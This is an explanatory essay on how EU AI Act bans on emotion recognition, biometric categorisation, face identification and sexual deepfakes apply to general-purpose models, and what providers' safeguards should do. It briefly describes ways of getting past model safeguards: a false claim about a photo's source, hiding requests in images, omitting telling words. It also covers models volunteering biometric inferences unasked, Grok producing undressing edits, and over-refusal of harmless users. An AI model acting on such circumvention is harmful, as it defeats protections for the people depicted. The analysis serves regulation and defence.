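# Enforcing bans on uses of AI when general-purpose models can already do the banned thing

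## Why is it hard to ban a use when the model already has the ability?

Use-based bans forbid using artificial intelligence for certain purposes or in certain contexts, without forbidding the technology itself. The best-known are in the European Union's AI Act, whose list of prohibited practices has applied since 2 February 2025. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, stresses that the Act prohibits practices and not technologies. The prohibited practices include emotion recognition at work and in education, which means inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data such as a face or voice. They also include biometric categorisation, which means using such data to sort people into sensitive groups such as race or religion, and social scoring, which means rating people over time on behaviour or personal traits in a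 way that leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment. With exceptions, the Act also bans the police from using live remote biometric identification in public places, which means identifying people at a distance by comparing their biometric data with a database.

A ban on a use of AI is easy to picture when a product does one job. HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*, an article in a trade magazine for personnel managers, quotes two of the European Commission's examples: a supermarket that uses cameras to track whether its employees are happy, and software that monitors a team's mood from the faces and voices on a video call. Developers designed that software to detect emotions, and an inspector can start with its sales brochure to find out what it is for. Similarly, *Article 3* of the Act, as the European Commission publishes it, defines a system's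 "intended purpose" as the use its supplier states in the instructions, marketing and technical documents.

A general assistant is marketed as able to help with nearly anything, not for one particular use. Suppose somebody uploads a photo of a meeting and asks, "what is going on here?" A helpful answer might be that this looks like a tense budget meeting, that the man at the head of the table is the chief executive of a well-known company, that the woman beside him seems irritated, and that the older South Asian man by the window has stopped listening. Without being asked to do any of this, the assistant has identified one person, inferred the moods of the other two, and guessed the age and ethnic origin of one of them.

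*Safe-LLaVA* (Kim, Swetha and colleagues, 2025) reports that models which handle both images and text often reveal race, gender, age, body weight and eye colour when nobody has asked for them. Liu, Le and Carlsson found that such models also leak private information in reply to general-purpose questions, though how much depends on the model. People often ask open questions. The *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) reports that when OpenAI sampled early traffic to GPT-4V, the 2023 version of GPT-4 that accepted images, a fifth of the prompts asked for a general explanation or description, such as "what", "where" or "who is this?" When outside testers asked an early version to advise a woman in a picture, it talked about body weight and body positivity.

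### Where the abilities come from

An incidental capability is an ability that a model picked up from broad training although nobody set out to build it. The clearest early case is CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) describes how CLIP was trained on 400 million pictures from the internet, each with the text that accompanied it. One part of CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a piece of text. In each training step, the model received 32,768 images and their texts. Training pushed the two lists of numbers closer together for each true pair and further apart for the more than one billion false pairs in the batch.

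The training data includes faces next to names, although that objective doesn't mention faces. Radford and colleagues collected pictures whose accompanying text contained any of 500,000 terms, including the titles of all Wikipedia articles above a certain search volume. Many popular Wikipedia articles are about people. If a caption contains a politician's name, a model that has linked the name to the face will match the picture and caption more often, so training rewards the link. CLIP could then name some celebrities from their faces without any further training for the task. Radford and colleagues also expected the number of pictures needed per person to keep falling as models grew more powerful.

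The same training also lets the user choose the task. An older image classifier came with a fixed list of categories. With CLIP, the user types the categories in ordinary words and the model picks the one that best fits the picture. Radford and colleagues tested CLIP with the labels "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person" alongside labels for race and gender. It sorted some of the faces into the crime categories, disproportionately those of people under 20. When they added the label "child", it put far fewer young people in those categories. So a user can build a crude criminal-face detector by typing three labels, and can change its results considerably by adding another. Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Evaluating CLIP* that this allows niche uses for which no tailored model or dataset exists. A regulator may therefore have no product to inspect until someone types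 the labels.

Emotion recognition arose in the same way. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found individual computing units inside CLIP that respond to particular emotions. They also found units that respond to one particular person, whether the input is a photograph, a drawing or an image of their written name.

Assistants that answer in sentences learn from a wider mix of data. OpenAI first trained GPT-4V to predict the next word in documents, using text and images from the internet and licensed sources, and then adjusted it towards answers that human raters preferred. Text is full of judgements of people, in references, court reports, gossip and complaints about tenants. To predict such text well, a model has to learn how writers judge people from their conduct, which is most of what a social score requires. Similarly, recordings come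 with subtitles and descriptions that mark a voice as angry or tearful, and a model trained on the recordings and this text can learn which voices fit which descriptions.

Training data also helps explain why these details turn up unasked. LLaVA is an open model that answers questions about images, and many researchers reuse its training data, a collection of captions and example answers. Kim and colleagues audited that data and found a great deal of biometric detail. *PrivMark* (2026), which reuses their cleaned version, reports that the cleaning removed mentions of age, gender, race, eye colour and body weight. Those mentions were in examples meant to teach a model what a good description looks like. A model trained on these examples learns to recognise the traits, and probably also learns that a good description mentions them.

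An ability that a model picks up incidentally can be weaker than one built on purpose. The Decoder's 2023 news report *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition* noted that GPT-4 could recognise prominent people whose pictures were common in its training data, but not people with few pictures online. The face search engines Clearview AI and PimEyes had no such limit. The chief executive in the meeting photo is therefore more at risk of being named from memory than the woman beside him, but reading her irritation does not depend on her being famous.

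### Ability, behaviour and use

Ability, behaviour and use are easy to confuse. An ability is something a model can do under some conditions. Behaviour is what it does with a given input. Use is what a person or organisation does with the model, in some setting and for some purpose.

Understanding AI's *We need to talk about facial recognition* reported in 2023 that the public version of GPT-4 declined to identify even famous people and would not say whether two pictures showed the same person. The model still had the ability to do these things, and OpenAI's tests separately measured how often it refused to identify a person and how often it was right when it answered.

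The meeting photo shows how the same model behaviour can serve different uses. The person who uploaded it might be blind, have been in the room, and want to know what everyone else could see. Or it might be a manager who keeps a file on which employees look bored. The model, picture, question and answer can be the same in both cases, but only the manager is doing what a ban on reading workers' emotions is meant to stop. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) contain a similar contrast. An employer who infers emotions at work breaks the ban, except for medical or safety purposes, even if the supplier's contract ruled that use out. An autistic person who uses an emotion recognition system in private life has no duties as its user under the EU AI Act.

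A ban on a use applies only to what people do with a model. It doesn't cover an ability that nobody uses, and a model's answer alone doesn't show whether anyone has broken the ban. The European rules also apply to the companies that supply AI systems, but even then the test is how a system is likely to behave or be used.

Banning the ability itself would be simpler to check, but it would also affect people whom no legislator wants to stop. Be My Eyes, an organisation that makes tools for blind and low-vision people, tested an assistant built on GPT-4V, and its testers repeatedly asked for descriptions of the faces of people they met, of people in social media posts and of themselves. They argued, reasonably, that sighted people get this information by looking. OpenAI decided to work towards describing faces without naming anyone, and left open whether models should infer gender, race or emotion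 from pictures at all.

The ability to infer emotions is also hard to remove without making the model worse at describing ordinary scenes. An assistant that says the people in a photo are arguing or celebrating has inferred something about their emotions from their faces and postures. Without such inferences, it could answer "what is going on here?" only by listing what is visible.

### Who controls what

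The law divides responsibility between several parties, and the distinction between a model and a system matters here. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) proposes that a model consists of trained parameters (the numbers set during training, also called weights) and an architecture, the structure they fit into. A system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. A general-purpose AI system is built on a general-purpose model and can serve many purposes, directly or inside other products.

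The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority, except in purely personal, non-professional activity. Suppose a laboratory trains a model, a software firm builds it into a tool that summarises meetings, and an insurance company buys the tool for its offices. The software firm is the tool's provider and the insurer is its deployer. An employee who uploads a meeting photo on the insurer's instructions is neither.

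The laboratory can retrain the model but cannot see what the insurer uses it for. The insurer knows why it wants the photo described but usually cannot change the model. The European Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that the provider of a general-purpose system that can infer emotions may be unable to know where somebody will use that function, or whether a medical or safety exception applies. A camera maker that sells emotion detectors to supermarkets could hardly claim this, because it knows where they will be used.

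### Drawing an ability out, and holding it back

Any safeguard has to cope with elicitation, which is any effort to make a model show an ability it has. The simplest method is to change the wording of a request. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4 matches facial recognition algorithms without explicit training in biometrics* reports that researchers got past ChatGPT's safeguards on faces with a false claim about where the picture came from. Other methods don't involve a request at all. For *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025), researchers fed faces into general models and trained a small, simple classifier to predict gender or ethnicity from the numbers that the image-processing part produced. Refusals can't prevent this, because the model doesn't write a reply. The most extreme method, available to someone who holds a copy of the weights, is to retrain the model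 itself.

Refusal training, one of three broad kinds of measures against this, teaches a model to decline certain requests while the underlying ability stays in its weights. For instance, OpenAI collected prompts from its testers, such as a photo of a person with the question "What is this person's personality type?", and trained GPT-4V to answer that it could not help. Refusal training is cheap compared with building a new model, and the provider can use it without knowing anything about the customer. But this lack of knowledge is also its main defect, because the blind participant and the manager with the file send the same photo and question, and a model trained to refuse one will refuse both. Declining lawful and harmless requests in this way is called over-refusal.

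A second approach tries to remove the ability itself. Data filtering takes material out of the training data so that the model never learns the ability, while unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses a chosen piece of knowledge or skill. As an example of filtering, Kim and colleagues cleaned the LLaVA data by supplying two versions of each entry that mentioned a biometric trait, one that deleted the mention but kept the rest of the scene and another that replaced the exchange with a refusal. If removal works, users can't get around the ban by rewording the question. But removal also prevents lawful uses of the ability, and abilities that arise from millions of ordinary captions are not stored in one place where somebody can find and delete them.

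Deployment controls leave the model unchanged and restrict its use through filters on inputs and outputs, limits on access, contract terms, and monitoring for misuse. In an early and crude example from 2023, The Decoder reported, GPT-4's image feature blurred faces and stopped describing people, though it still described their surroundings. OpenAI also extracted written text from uploaded images so that users could not get a forbidden request past the text filters by putting it in a picture. Of the three families, only deployment controls can take account of who the customer is and what the customer has agreed to, and a use-based ban depends on facts of this kind. But these controls work only while the provider runs the system. Radford and colleagues published CLIP's weights for anyone to download, as many developers of open-weights models have done since, and a filter on the original company's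 servers has no effect on a copy running on someone else's machine.

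## How do the European Union's original bans apply to general-purpose systems?

Article 5 of the AI Act originally banned eight practices, and a ban on AI-generated sexual deepfakes was added in December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview page. Two of the original bans cover manipulating people and exploiting their vulnerabilities. The other six, at points (c) to (h) of Article 5(1), cover judging or recognising people, which general-purpose models have incidentally learned to do.

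Each ban takes up only a few lines of the Act, so most of the detail comes from the European Commission's guidelines. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission approved the guidelines in February 2025, and heise online's *AI Act in practice* reported that formal adoption would follow once they were translated into all the official languages. The translations have been available since 29 July 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), on an Italian legal website, dates formal adoption to July 2025. The Commission has updated its overview page since legislators amended the Act in 2026, and the page still refers readers to these guidelines.

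### What each ban requires

A ban applies only when all of its conditions are met. The conditions concern the purpose of the use, the place or the user.

| Point | Banned practice | Purpose or result | Place | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (c) | Social scoring | Unjustified or disproportionate bad treatment, or bad treatment in a context unrelated to the data | Anywhere | Public or private |
| (d) | Crime prediction | Assessing a person's risk of offending solely from profiling or personality traits | Anywhere | Public authorities, and private bodies in some cases |
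| (e) | Face scraping | Building a facial recognition database by untargeted collection | Images from the internet or CCTV | Public or private |
| (f) | Emotion recognition | Any purpose except medical or safety reasons | Workplaces and educational institutions | Public or private |
| (g) | Biometric categorisation | Inferring race, political opinions, union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | Anywhere | Public or private |
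| (h) | Live remote biometric identification | Law enforcement, with three exceptions | Physical places open to the public | Police and those acting for them |

Points (c) to (g) ban both the supply and the use of such systems, while point (h) bans only the use. A company may therefore sell cameras capable of live facial recognition to the police, who may install them all over a city. The police break the ban only if they use the cameras in a forbidden way, such as identifying passers-by indiscriminately.

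Whether social scoring is unlawful depends mostly on what information the model uses and how people are treated as a result of its answer. A score can be a number, a ranking or a label, so a chatbot's verdict that somebody is an unreliable tenant might qualify. But it has to draw on behaviour or traits over a period of time, and it has to lead to bad treatment of the kind in the table. The European Commission's examples of unlawful scoring include an insurer that uses a customer's bank spending to set the price of life insurance, and a town that withdraws benefits from "less trustworthy" residents, partly because they returned library books late. A car insurer may still raise the premium of a customer whose in-car device shows speeding, if the increase is proportionate. The ban can also apply where a human makes the final decision, if the AI's score played a sufficiently important part in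 it.

According to the European Commission, the ban on face scraping doesn't cover collections of faces that developers use only to train or test models, where nobody identifies the people in them. General-purpose models learn from huge numbers of pictures, often with names beside them, and the Commission doesn't discuss a model like CLIP, which learned to name some celebrities from such data. Its guidelines define a database as a collection organised for rapid search and retrieval, and a model's weights don't fit that description well. The ban also doesn't cover an assistant that takes one person's photo and searches the web for matches, because the Commission regards that as targeted scraping. But telling an AI agent to collect faces one group at a time until it has nearly everyone's would break the ban, because the result is the same as collecting them all at once.

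Biometric categorisation is unlawful only for the traits in the table, which don't include age or eye colour. The inference must also come from the body or voice, so a guess based on a headscarf or a cross doesn't count. The European Commission distinguishes between sorting people by skin colour, which this ban allows, and claiming to work out their race from their voice, which it doesn't. An assistant describing a picture can go from skin colour to race by changing a single word. Still, the Commission says that the ban covers only systems whose objective is to infer one of the listed traits. An assistant that mentions in passing that a man in a meeting photo looks South Asian probably doesn't break the ban, but a nightclub that submits every guest's photo and asks for their race very probably does. The ban exempts researchers who label a lawfully acquired set of faces by race to check that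 it represents everyone.

### Naming a person in a photo

Point (h) of the AI Act's bans applies only when somebody uses a remote biometric identification system in real time, in a physical place open to the public, and for law enforcement. The Act therefore doesn't ban all use of AI to identify people by their faces. For example, point (h) doesn't cover a tourist who uploads a holiday photo and asks who the man in the background is.

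Many uses that are more intrusive also fall outside the ban. The European Commission says that a hotel may use live face recognition to spot VIP guests, and a shopping mall may use it to find shoplifters, without breaking Article 5. The mall's search becomes unlawful if the police entrust the mall with it. The police themselves may use live recognition to look for missing people and the victims of certain crimes, to prevent threats to life or terrorist attacks, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes, if national law authorises it. Article 5 doesn't stop them from using face recognition on recorded footage. In one of the Commission's examples, the police find the organiser of an unannounced street protest by comparing CCTV images with photos on social media. The Commission doubts that such a search is strictly necessary, as data protection law requires, but doesn't consider it a banned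 practice.

The ban could in principle cover a general assistant. The European Commission says that a police officer who secretly photographs someone with a phone and submits the picture for an immediate search may break the ban, depending on the circumstances. However, the Commission also calls comparison with a database indispensable to remote biometric identification. A model that names a politician from what it learned in training doesn't look anything up, so on a literal reading it might not be an identification system, even when a police officer uses it. A court could reasonably reject that reading, because the person in the street loses their anonymity either way, but the Commission's guidelines don't address the point.

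Data protection law governs much of what Article 5 does not ban. The European Commission lists several cases in which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prevented live face recognition by private bodies or schools. The Dutch data protection authority warned a supermarket because it had no valid legal basis for scanning customers' faces to prevent shoplifting. A court in Marseille rejected a trial of face recognition in two schools because less intrusive means, such as badges, would have been enough. The AI Act also classifies identification systems outside the ban as high-risk, so their providers and users must meet stricter requirements.

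### Emotion in a text, a voice or a face

The emotion ban doesn't mention biometric data, but the European Commission interprets it as covering only systems that infer emotions from such data. This interpretation makes the ban consistent with the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system and its other rules on such systems. The Act defines biometric data more broadly than the GDPR does, because the data don't need to identify anyone. The definition includes faces, voices, posture and the rhythm of a person's typing, but not the content of what they write.

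As the Commission reads the ban, an employer can paste a worker's emails into an assistant and ask whether she resents her boss, but he can't upload her voicemail and ask the same question. He could also have the voicemail transcribed and ask about the transcript. The guidelines don't mention this workaround, but their treatment of text suggests that it would work. The distinction between text and biometric data was easier to maintain when one product analysed faces and another analysed text. A general-purpose model accepts both in one conversation, so the employer can choose whichever is lawful.

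The narrow reading is defensible. The European Commission argues that the bans in general should be interpreted narrowly, because violations interfere most with other people's freedoms and carry the highest fines. The Act's preamble also raises doubts about the science of recognising emotions, since people express them differently across cultures and situations. But the preamble gives a second reason for the ban, the imbalance of power between employer and worker, which is just as great when the employer analyses emails. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, so a court could follow the ban's broader wording and apply it to text.

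The Commission also distinguishes expressions from emotions. A broadcaster may use a system to count how often its newsreaders smile, but a system that concludes that a newsreader is happy is recognising an emotion. Pain and tiredness are physical states, so a system may warn a driver who is nodding off. A provider could teach a model to write "she is frowning" instead of "she is annoyed", which would help keep a single description outside the ban. The ban would still apply to an employer who fed a week of these descriptions back into the model to get a mood score, because it covers the use of expressions to infer emotions.

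The medical and safety exceptions are also narrow. An employer may not monitor staff for burnout or general stress. Helping an autistic employee or making work more accessible to a blind one is allowed, and blind testers had asked OpenAI for this kind of description. But the European Commission says therapeutic use means using medical devices with the EU's CE safety mark. General assistants don't normally have one, so it is unclear how far an employer could rely on an ordinary chatbot for this.

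### The same question from four people

Suppose four people each upload a short video of someone talking and ask an assistant, "how does this person feel?"

The first is a friend who wants to know whether she has upset him. She isn't acting in a workplace or school, and the Act puts no duties on people who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional activity. The European Commission interprets this exclusion strictly. It doesn't cover a freelancer, journalist or doctor who uses the system for work, or any criminal activity, even if nobody profits. The exclusion applies only to the user, so the provider keeps its duties for the same system.

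If a recruiter uploads part of a job interview and asks a general-purpose system how the candidate seemed to feel, the ban applies, because the Commission counts candidates as part of the workplace. If the recruiter is following the firm's procedures, the firm is the deployer and is responsible. On the Commission's reading, the ban would not apply if the recruiter asked the same question about the candidate's cover letter.

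A teacher also cannot lawfully upload a recording of a pupil in an online lesson to see whether the pupil is interested. The guidelines allow emotion recognition in role play, such as when a school trains actors, as long as the results can't affect anyone's marks. They also allow a language-learning app that detects emotions if people use it by choice, but the ban applies once a school requires its students to use it.

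Article 5(1)(f) doesn't forbid a call centre from using emotion recognition to detect which customers are getting angry, because customers are neither staff nor students. The Commission mentions that this could help employees cope with difficult callers. The centre breaks the ban if it tracks its employees' anger, even though both voices are on the same recording. It may use emotion recognition to train an employee only if the results don't reach the personnel department or affect the employee's job in any way.

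The call centre still has other rules to follow. Under the Act, emotion recognition outside the ban is high-risk, and a deployer that repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use can take on a provider's duties. But the 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk duties for this group of uses by 16 months, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes. Tech Jacks Solutions, a website for compliance staff, gives the new date as 2 December 2027.

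The friend and the call centre are allowed to ask their question, but the recruiter and the teacher are not, even though the assistant might receive the same words from all four. The video might contain a clue to the setting, such as a classroom wall, but not if it shows only a face against a blurred background.

### What the Commission asks of providers

Paragraphs 39 to 41 of the February 2025 text of the guidelines deal with this problem. Paragraph 39 confirms that the bans apply to every AI system, including general-purpose ones. The European Commission expects each company to take the measures it is best placed to take, given its role and its control over the system.

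Under paragraph 40, deployers must not use any system in a banned way or bypass the provider's safeguards. Providers must not release systems that are "reasonably likely to behave or be directly used" in a banned way. The Commission bases this on the wording of the bans, all of which, except point (h), cover supply as well as use. It also expects providers to build in effective and verifiable safeguards against foreseeable misuse, where feasible and proportionate, and to exclude banned uses in their contracts. Its example is a chatbot that might manipulate people. The provider can test for that before release, because harmful manipulation is a fault in the chatbot wherever somebody uses it.

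Reading emotions, by contrast, is unlawful only in some places. Paragraph 41 therefore requires less of providers where a ban depends on a very specific purpose. They may have few technical options and have to rely mainly on instructions and on terms that forbid the banned use. A provider that can't tell where customers use its system to read emotions can still use its terms to forbid this in workplaces and schools, and explain the rule in its instructions. If it learns from a complaint or from checks on its own platform that a customer is breaking the rule, it must take appropriate measures. It may also need to monitor for misuse in some cases, but the Commission says this should not become general monitoring of what deployers do.

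It isn't clear how to measure likelihood under paragraph 40. If an assistant has hundreds of millions of users, some recruiter will almost certainly ask it about a candidate's mood, though any one customer is unlikely to. If likelihood were measured across all users, paragraph 40 would keep nearly every assistant that handles images or sound off the European market, unless its safeguards were very good. Paragraph 41 shows that the European Commission doesn't intend this, but it doesn't set a threshold.

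Two footnotes complicate this position. The first lists the bans that depend on a very specific purpose as points (d) to (h). This leaves out social scoring, even though a chatbot's provider is even less likely to know where a customer's data came from, or how the customer will later use a score, than to know that a video shows a job interview. The list also includes point (h), although that point doesn't restrict providers at all. The second footnote suggests that, when a company puts a system on the market, the mere capability to infer emotions may satisfy one condition of the emotion ban. The ban also requires a link to a workplace or educational institution, so a general assistant isn't banned merely because it can infer emotions.

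### Models and open releases

The bans in Article 5 of the AI Act apply to AI systems and don't mention models. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the latest amendments marked, shows that Article 2 lists suppliers of AI systems separately from suppliers of general-purpose models. The duties of model providers are in Chapter V, which has applied since 2 August 2025, as Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission adopted guidelines on scope of obligations for general-purpose AI models* notes.

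A laboratory that runs its own chat assistant, or supplies one through an interface that other software can call, is the provider of a system, so Article 5 applies to it directly. But if the laboratory supplies only a model, and a software firm builds this into a product, the firm becomes the provider of that product. The firm then has the duty not to release a system likely to be misused, even though the laboratory chose the training data and decided what the model would refuse.

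The software firm can filter requests and choose its customers. If it only rents access to the model, it usually can't filter the training data or remove an ability from the weights. The European Commission asks only for feasible measures, so the firm can probably meet its duty without those steps. Article 5 doesn't require the laboratory to take them either, as long as the laboratory supplies only the model. This gap affects the safeguards that would be hardest for an employer or school to get around.

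The Act exempts many free and open-source systems from its rules, but not those that fall under Article 5, which contains the bans. Giving a system away free of charge can also count as placing it on the market, if done in the course of a commercial activity. Open weights on their own, however, are a model rather than a system. An employer that downloads them and builds a tool to infer its staff's emotions from their faces is both the provider and the deployer of that tool and breaks the ban in both roles, though the people who published the weights may never know about it.

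### Can anyone prevent the use?

There is a good case for the Commission's division of responsibility. Only the employer knows its purpose, and a provider that blocked every such question would also refuse the friend and the call centre. If the provider asked users for their reasons, the recruiter could lie. Similarly, a ban on discriminatory hiring applies to the employer, and nobody expects the maker of a spreadsheet to check how it is used.

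But the comparison with a spreadsheet is limited, because a spreadsheet can't judge a candidate's face. The Commission also relies heavily on the employer, who wants the banned result. The provider has to act if it discovers misuse, but the guidelines require only limited checking, so a provider that checks less will find less misuse that it has to act on. If a recruiter uses a private account on a personal phone, even the employer may not know. In that case, nobody who could stop the recruiter knows, and the candidate probably doesn't either.

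This weakness is limited to improvised uses of a general assistant. A firm that builds an interview tool on a general-purpose model, and advertises that the tool detects nervousness, has given its product a banned purpose. The firm can't claim not to know where customers will use it. A laboratory that operates the model for this firm may see the instructions to assess job candidates, and would then know much more than paragraph 41 assumes.

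Users also often explain their situation to an assistant to get better answers, so a recruiter might write "this is a candidate for a sales job". A model can learn to decline when a request mentions a candidate or pupil and still answer a friend who asks the same question. That seems feasible and proportionate, which is the test in paragraph 40. The Commission's emotion example mentions only terms, instructions and a response to known misuse. Those measures are sensible when the context is hidden, but too lenient when the user states it in the request. A recruiter who knows the rule could leave out the word "candidate", so refusals would mainly stop people who don't realise they are breaking the law.

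The European Commission calls its guidelines a first interpretation and has promised to review them in light of experience, so it could still ask providers for more. Legislators have already been more specific about the new ban on sexual deepfakes. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists data cleaning and refusal training among the safeguards that providers could use.

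## What does the 2026 ban on sexual deepfakes demand of a general-purpose system?

A provider can break the European Union's ban on sexual deepfakes without intending its system to make them. The ban covers systems that can produce the forbidden material even if nobody built them for that purpose, and whether such a system is lawful depends mostly on its safeguards. The older bans in Article 5 of the AI Act contain no rule written for unintended capabilities, so the European Commission had to suggest one in its guidelines.

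### How the ban arose

In early 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to edit photos of real women, and in some cases children, so that they appeared in bikinis or transparent clothing. Apps made for undressing people in photos were already common, but Grok was a general-purpose assistant, and its users only had to type a request.

By late February, Spain had proposed adding a ban to the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify the AI Act. The Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects the member states' reactions. Belgium, Ireland and Slovenia supported Spain's aim, though Ireland asked for careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences and Slovenia warned against duplicating existing EU law. Finland opposed any new prohibitions, arguing that they could delay the package and that companies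 needed to know well before August which rules would apply.

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) dates the Council's negotiating position to 13 March and the Parliament's to 26 March, and lists the ban on sexual deepfakes among the main points. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records its 16 June vote for the agreed text. The resulting Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 dates from 8 July, and the ban has applied since 2 December. The preamble gives the widespread use of systems that generate such material as a reason for the change, though it doesn't mention Grok.

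*The AI Omnibus*, by AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation that studies automated decisions, calls the harms of sexual deepfakes real and severe. But it objects that legislators put the ban into a supposedly technical legislative file, although the Act already had a way of reviewing its prohibitions, and that they left emotion recognition against "people on the move" legal. The haste may help explain why the legislators wrote a detailed test for the new ban and didn't revisit the old ones.

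### What counts as a sexual deepfake

The ban consists of two new points in Article 5(1). Point (ba) covers realistic images, video, audio or similar material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows the person in sexually explicit activities, without that person's explicit consent. The person must consent to the generation or manipulation itself, and agreeing to the original photo isn't enough. Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material. It has an exception for people who have a right under national law to produce the material, such as police in an investigation or testers checking whether a system complies with the ban.

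"Realistic" describes the person, not the scene, so a believable nude of a politician standing on the moon counts. The invented body doesn't have to resemble the real one. Cartoons don't count, and neither do realistic pictures of somebody partly undressed, as long as they show no sexual activity and no intimate parts, which include exposed buttocks and female breasts. This allows for apps that let people try on clothes, but it also means that many of the bikini pictures that made Grok notorious would fall outside point (ba).

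Under Article 5(1b), editing an existing intimate picture isn't "manipulation" if the edit doesn't expose more of the body or change the nature of the sexual activity. So a photo editor doesn't break the ban by brightening a nude or replacing its background.

### When a provider breaks the ban

Article 5(1a) limits the ban on supplying these systems to two cases. In the simpler one, making the forbidden material is the system's intended purpose. An inspector can often establish this from the advertising, as with the older emotion detectors.

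The other case matters more for general-purpose systems, which have some different purpose or no particular purpose. All of these conditions must be met:

1. The system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functions make the forbidden material a reasonably foreseeable outcome.
2. The outcome is reproducible.
3. Users can get it without significant technical modification.
4. The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent the material and to correct misuse that the provider has observed or that others have reported.

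Because the list of causes includes training and capabilities, a provider can't defend itself by saying that the ability was incidental, even though it often will be. A model that has separately learned to draw naked bodies and to edit a photo while keeping the face recognisable can combine the two. Artists and doctors have good reasons to want the first ability, and almost everyone who edits photos wants the second.

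The Regulation doesn't forbid either ability. According to its preamble, the ban shouldn't stop providers from developing the technical capability to generate or manipulate images, video or audio. A laboratory may therefore train such a model and experiment with it. It breaks the ban only if it supplies a system without adequate safeguards that lets people readily combine the two abilities on a real person.

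The Regulation doesn't define "reproducible" either. The word presumably excludes a result that nobody can get again. But image generators usually make a different picture on each attempt, so a request that fails 49 times out of 50 will still work for a patient user. A sensible test would be whether an ordinary user who keeps trying will succeed, not whether the first attempt does.

The last condition requires both prevention and correction. A provider with excellent filters still fails the condition if it has no way to handle reports that people are getting past them.

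### When a user breaks the ban

A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. It makes no difference whether the system had poor safeguards or the deployer got around good ones. An advertising agency that uses a badly protected image generator to make pictures of shoes does not break the ban, and neither does one that produces a nude by accident.

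Many of the people who make sexual deepfakes are private individuals, and the Act's exclusion of personal use may protect them. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines don't extend that exclusion to criminal acts, but Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, points out that the guidelines don't cover the new ban. Even if the same interpretation applies, a teenager who undresses a classmate's photo at home would lose the exclusion only if making the picture is a crime under national law. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) note in *Addition to the AI Act*, a policy brief for AlgorithmWatch, that national rules on digital sexual violence still vary widely. The AI Act's effect on private abuse therefore depends heavily on what providers do.

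### Which safeguards the legislators had in mind

Recital 12, the paragraph of the preamble that explains the ban, lists measures that providers could take. Data cleaning and refusal training change what the model learns. The others control the system around the model: safe prompt design, checks on requests and outputs, content classifiers and filters, usage restrictions, detection of abuse, and a way for people to report material and have the provider act on it. The recital doesn't rank these measures or make any of them compulsory. The list is open, so a provider could also use unlearning, which the recital doesn't mention.

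Recital 12 also explains what "reasonable" and "adequate" mean in the test. Measures must be reasonable for the specific system. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the forbidden material. So a provider must be able to show that its filter works, even if everyone else uses the same one.

This explanation is in some tension with Article 5(1a), which requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, a higher standard than sufficiently reducing it. The article is binding, while a recital only helps to interpret it, so a strict court could hold providers to the higher standard. The lower one is more realistic. Before legislators had agreed on the text, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann argued that nobody can guarantee that users won't get around a safeguard, so the ban should cover only systems without adequate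 safeguards. The final law largely follows this approach.

A provider must still plan for reasonably foreseeable circumvention that doesn't involve significant technical modification. Rewording a request or falsely claiming to be the person in the photo would surely qualify. If somebody observes or reports a successful trick, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable for the system and the way it was released. The recital mentions open-source release as an example. Providers that keep control of a system, for instance by running it on their own website, may also have to track and report misuse, within the limits of privacy law.

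### Three providers

The first case is an app that its operator advertises as removing the clothes from people in uploaded photos. The operator might say that the app is only for photos of people who have consented. The legislators left room for such apps, but in recital 12 they expect them to have suitable means of reliably collecting and demonstrating the consent of the person depicted, and a box that the uploader ticks records only the uploader's claim.

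Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most-visited nudifier sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning of 2 December. The sites had drawn 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, and their main concession to the law seemed to be checkboxes and pop-up warnings about consent. Reporters gave ten sites a lifelike picture of a person who didn't exist. None rejected the picture because of its content, eight started undressing the person without payment, and six displayed a nude for free.

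The test produced no banned material, since the person wasn't real, and it can't prove what the sites would have done with a real photo. But a site that asked for proof of consent from the person depicted should have rejected that picture, because nobody could have supplied any. On the same day, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the spread of such apps.

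Mantzarlis also found that at least two of the sites sent photos to a model they labelled Qwen, an open-weights model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It is unclear from the label which version they used or whether they had altered it, but the finding suggests that a dedicated app can be little more than a website in front of a general-purpose model. In that case, the operator is the provider of a new system with a banned purpose, whatever the model's developer intended.

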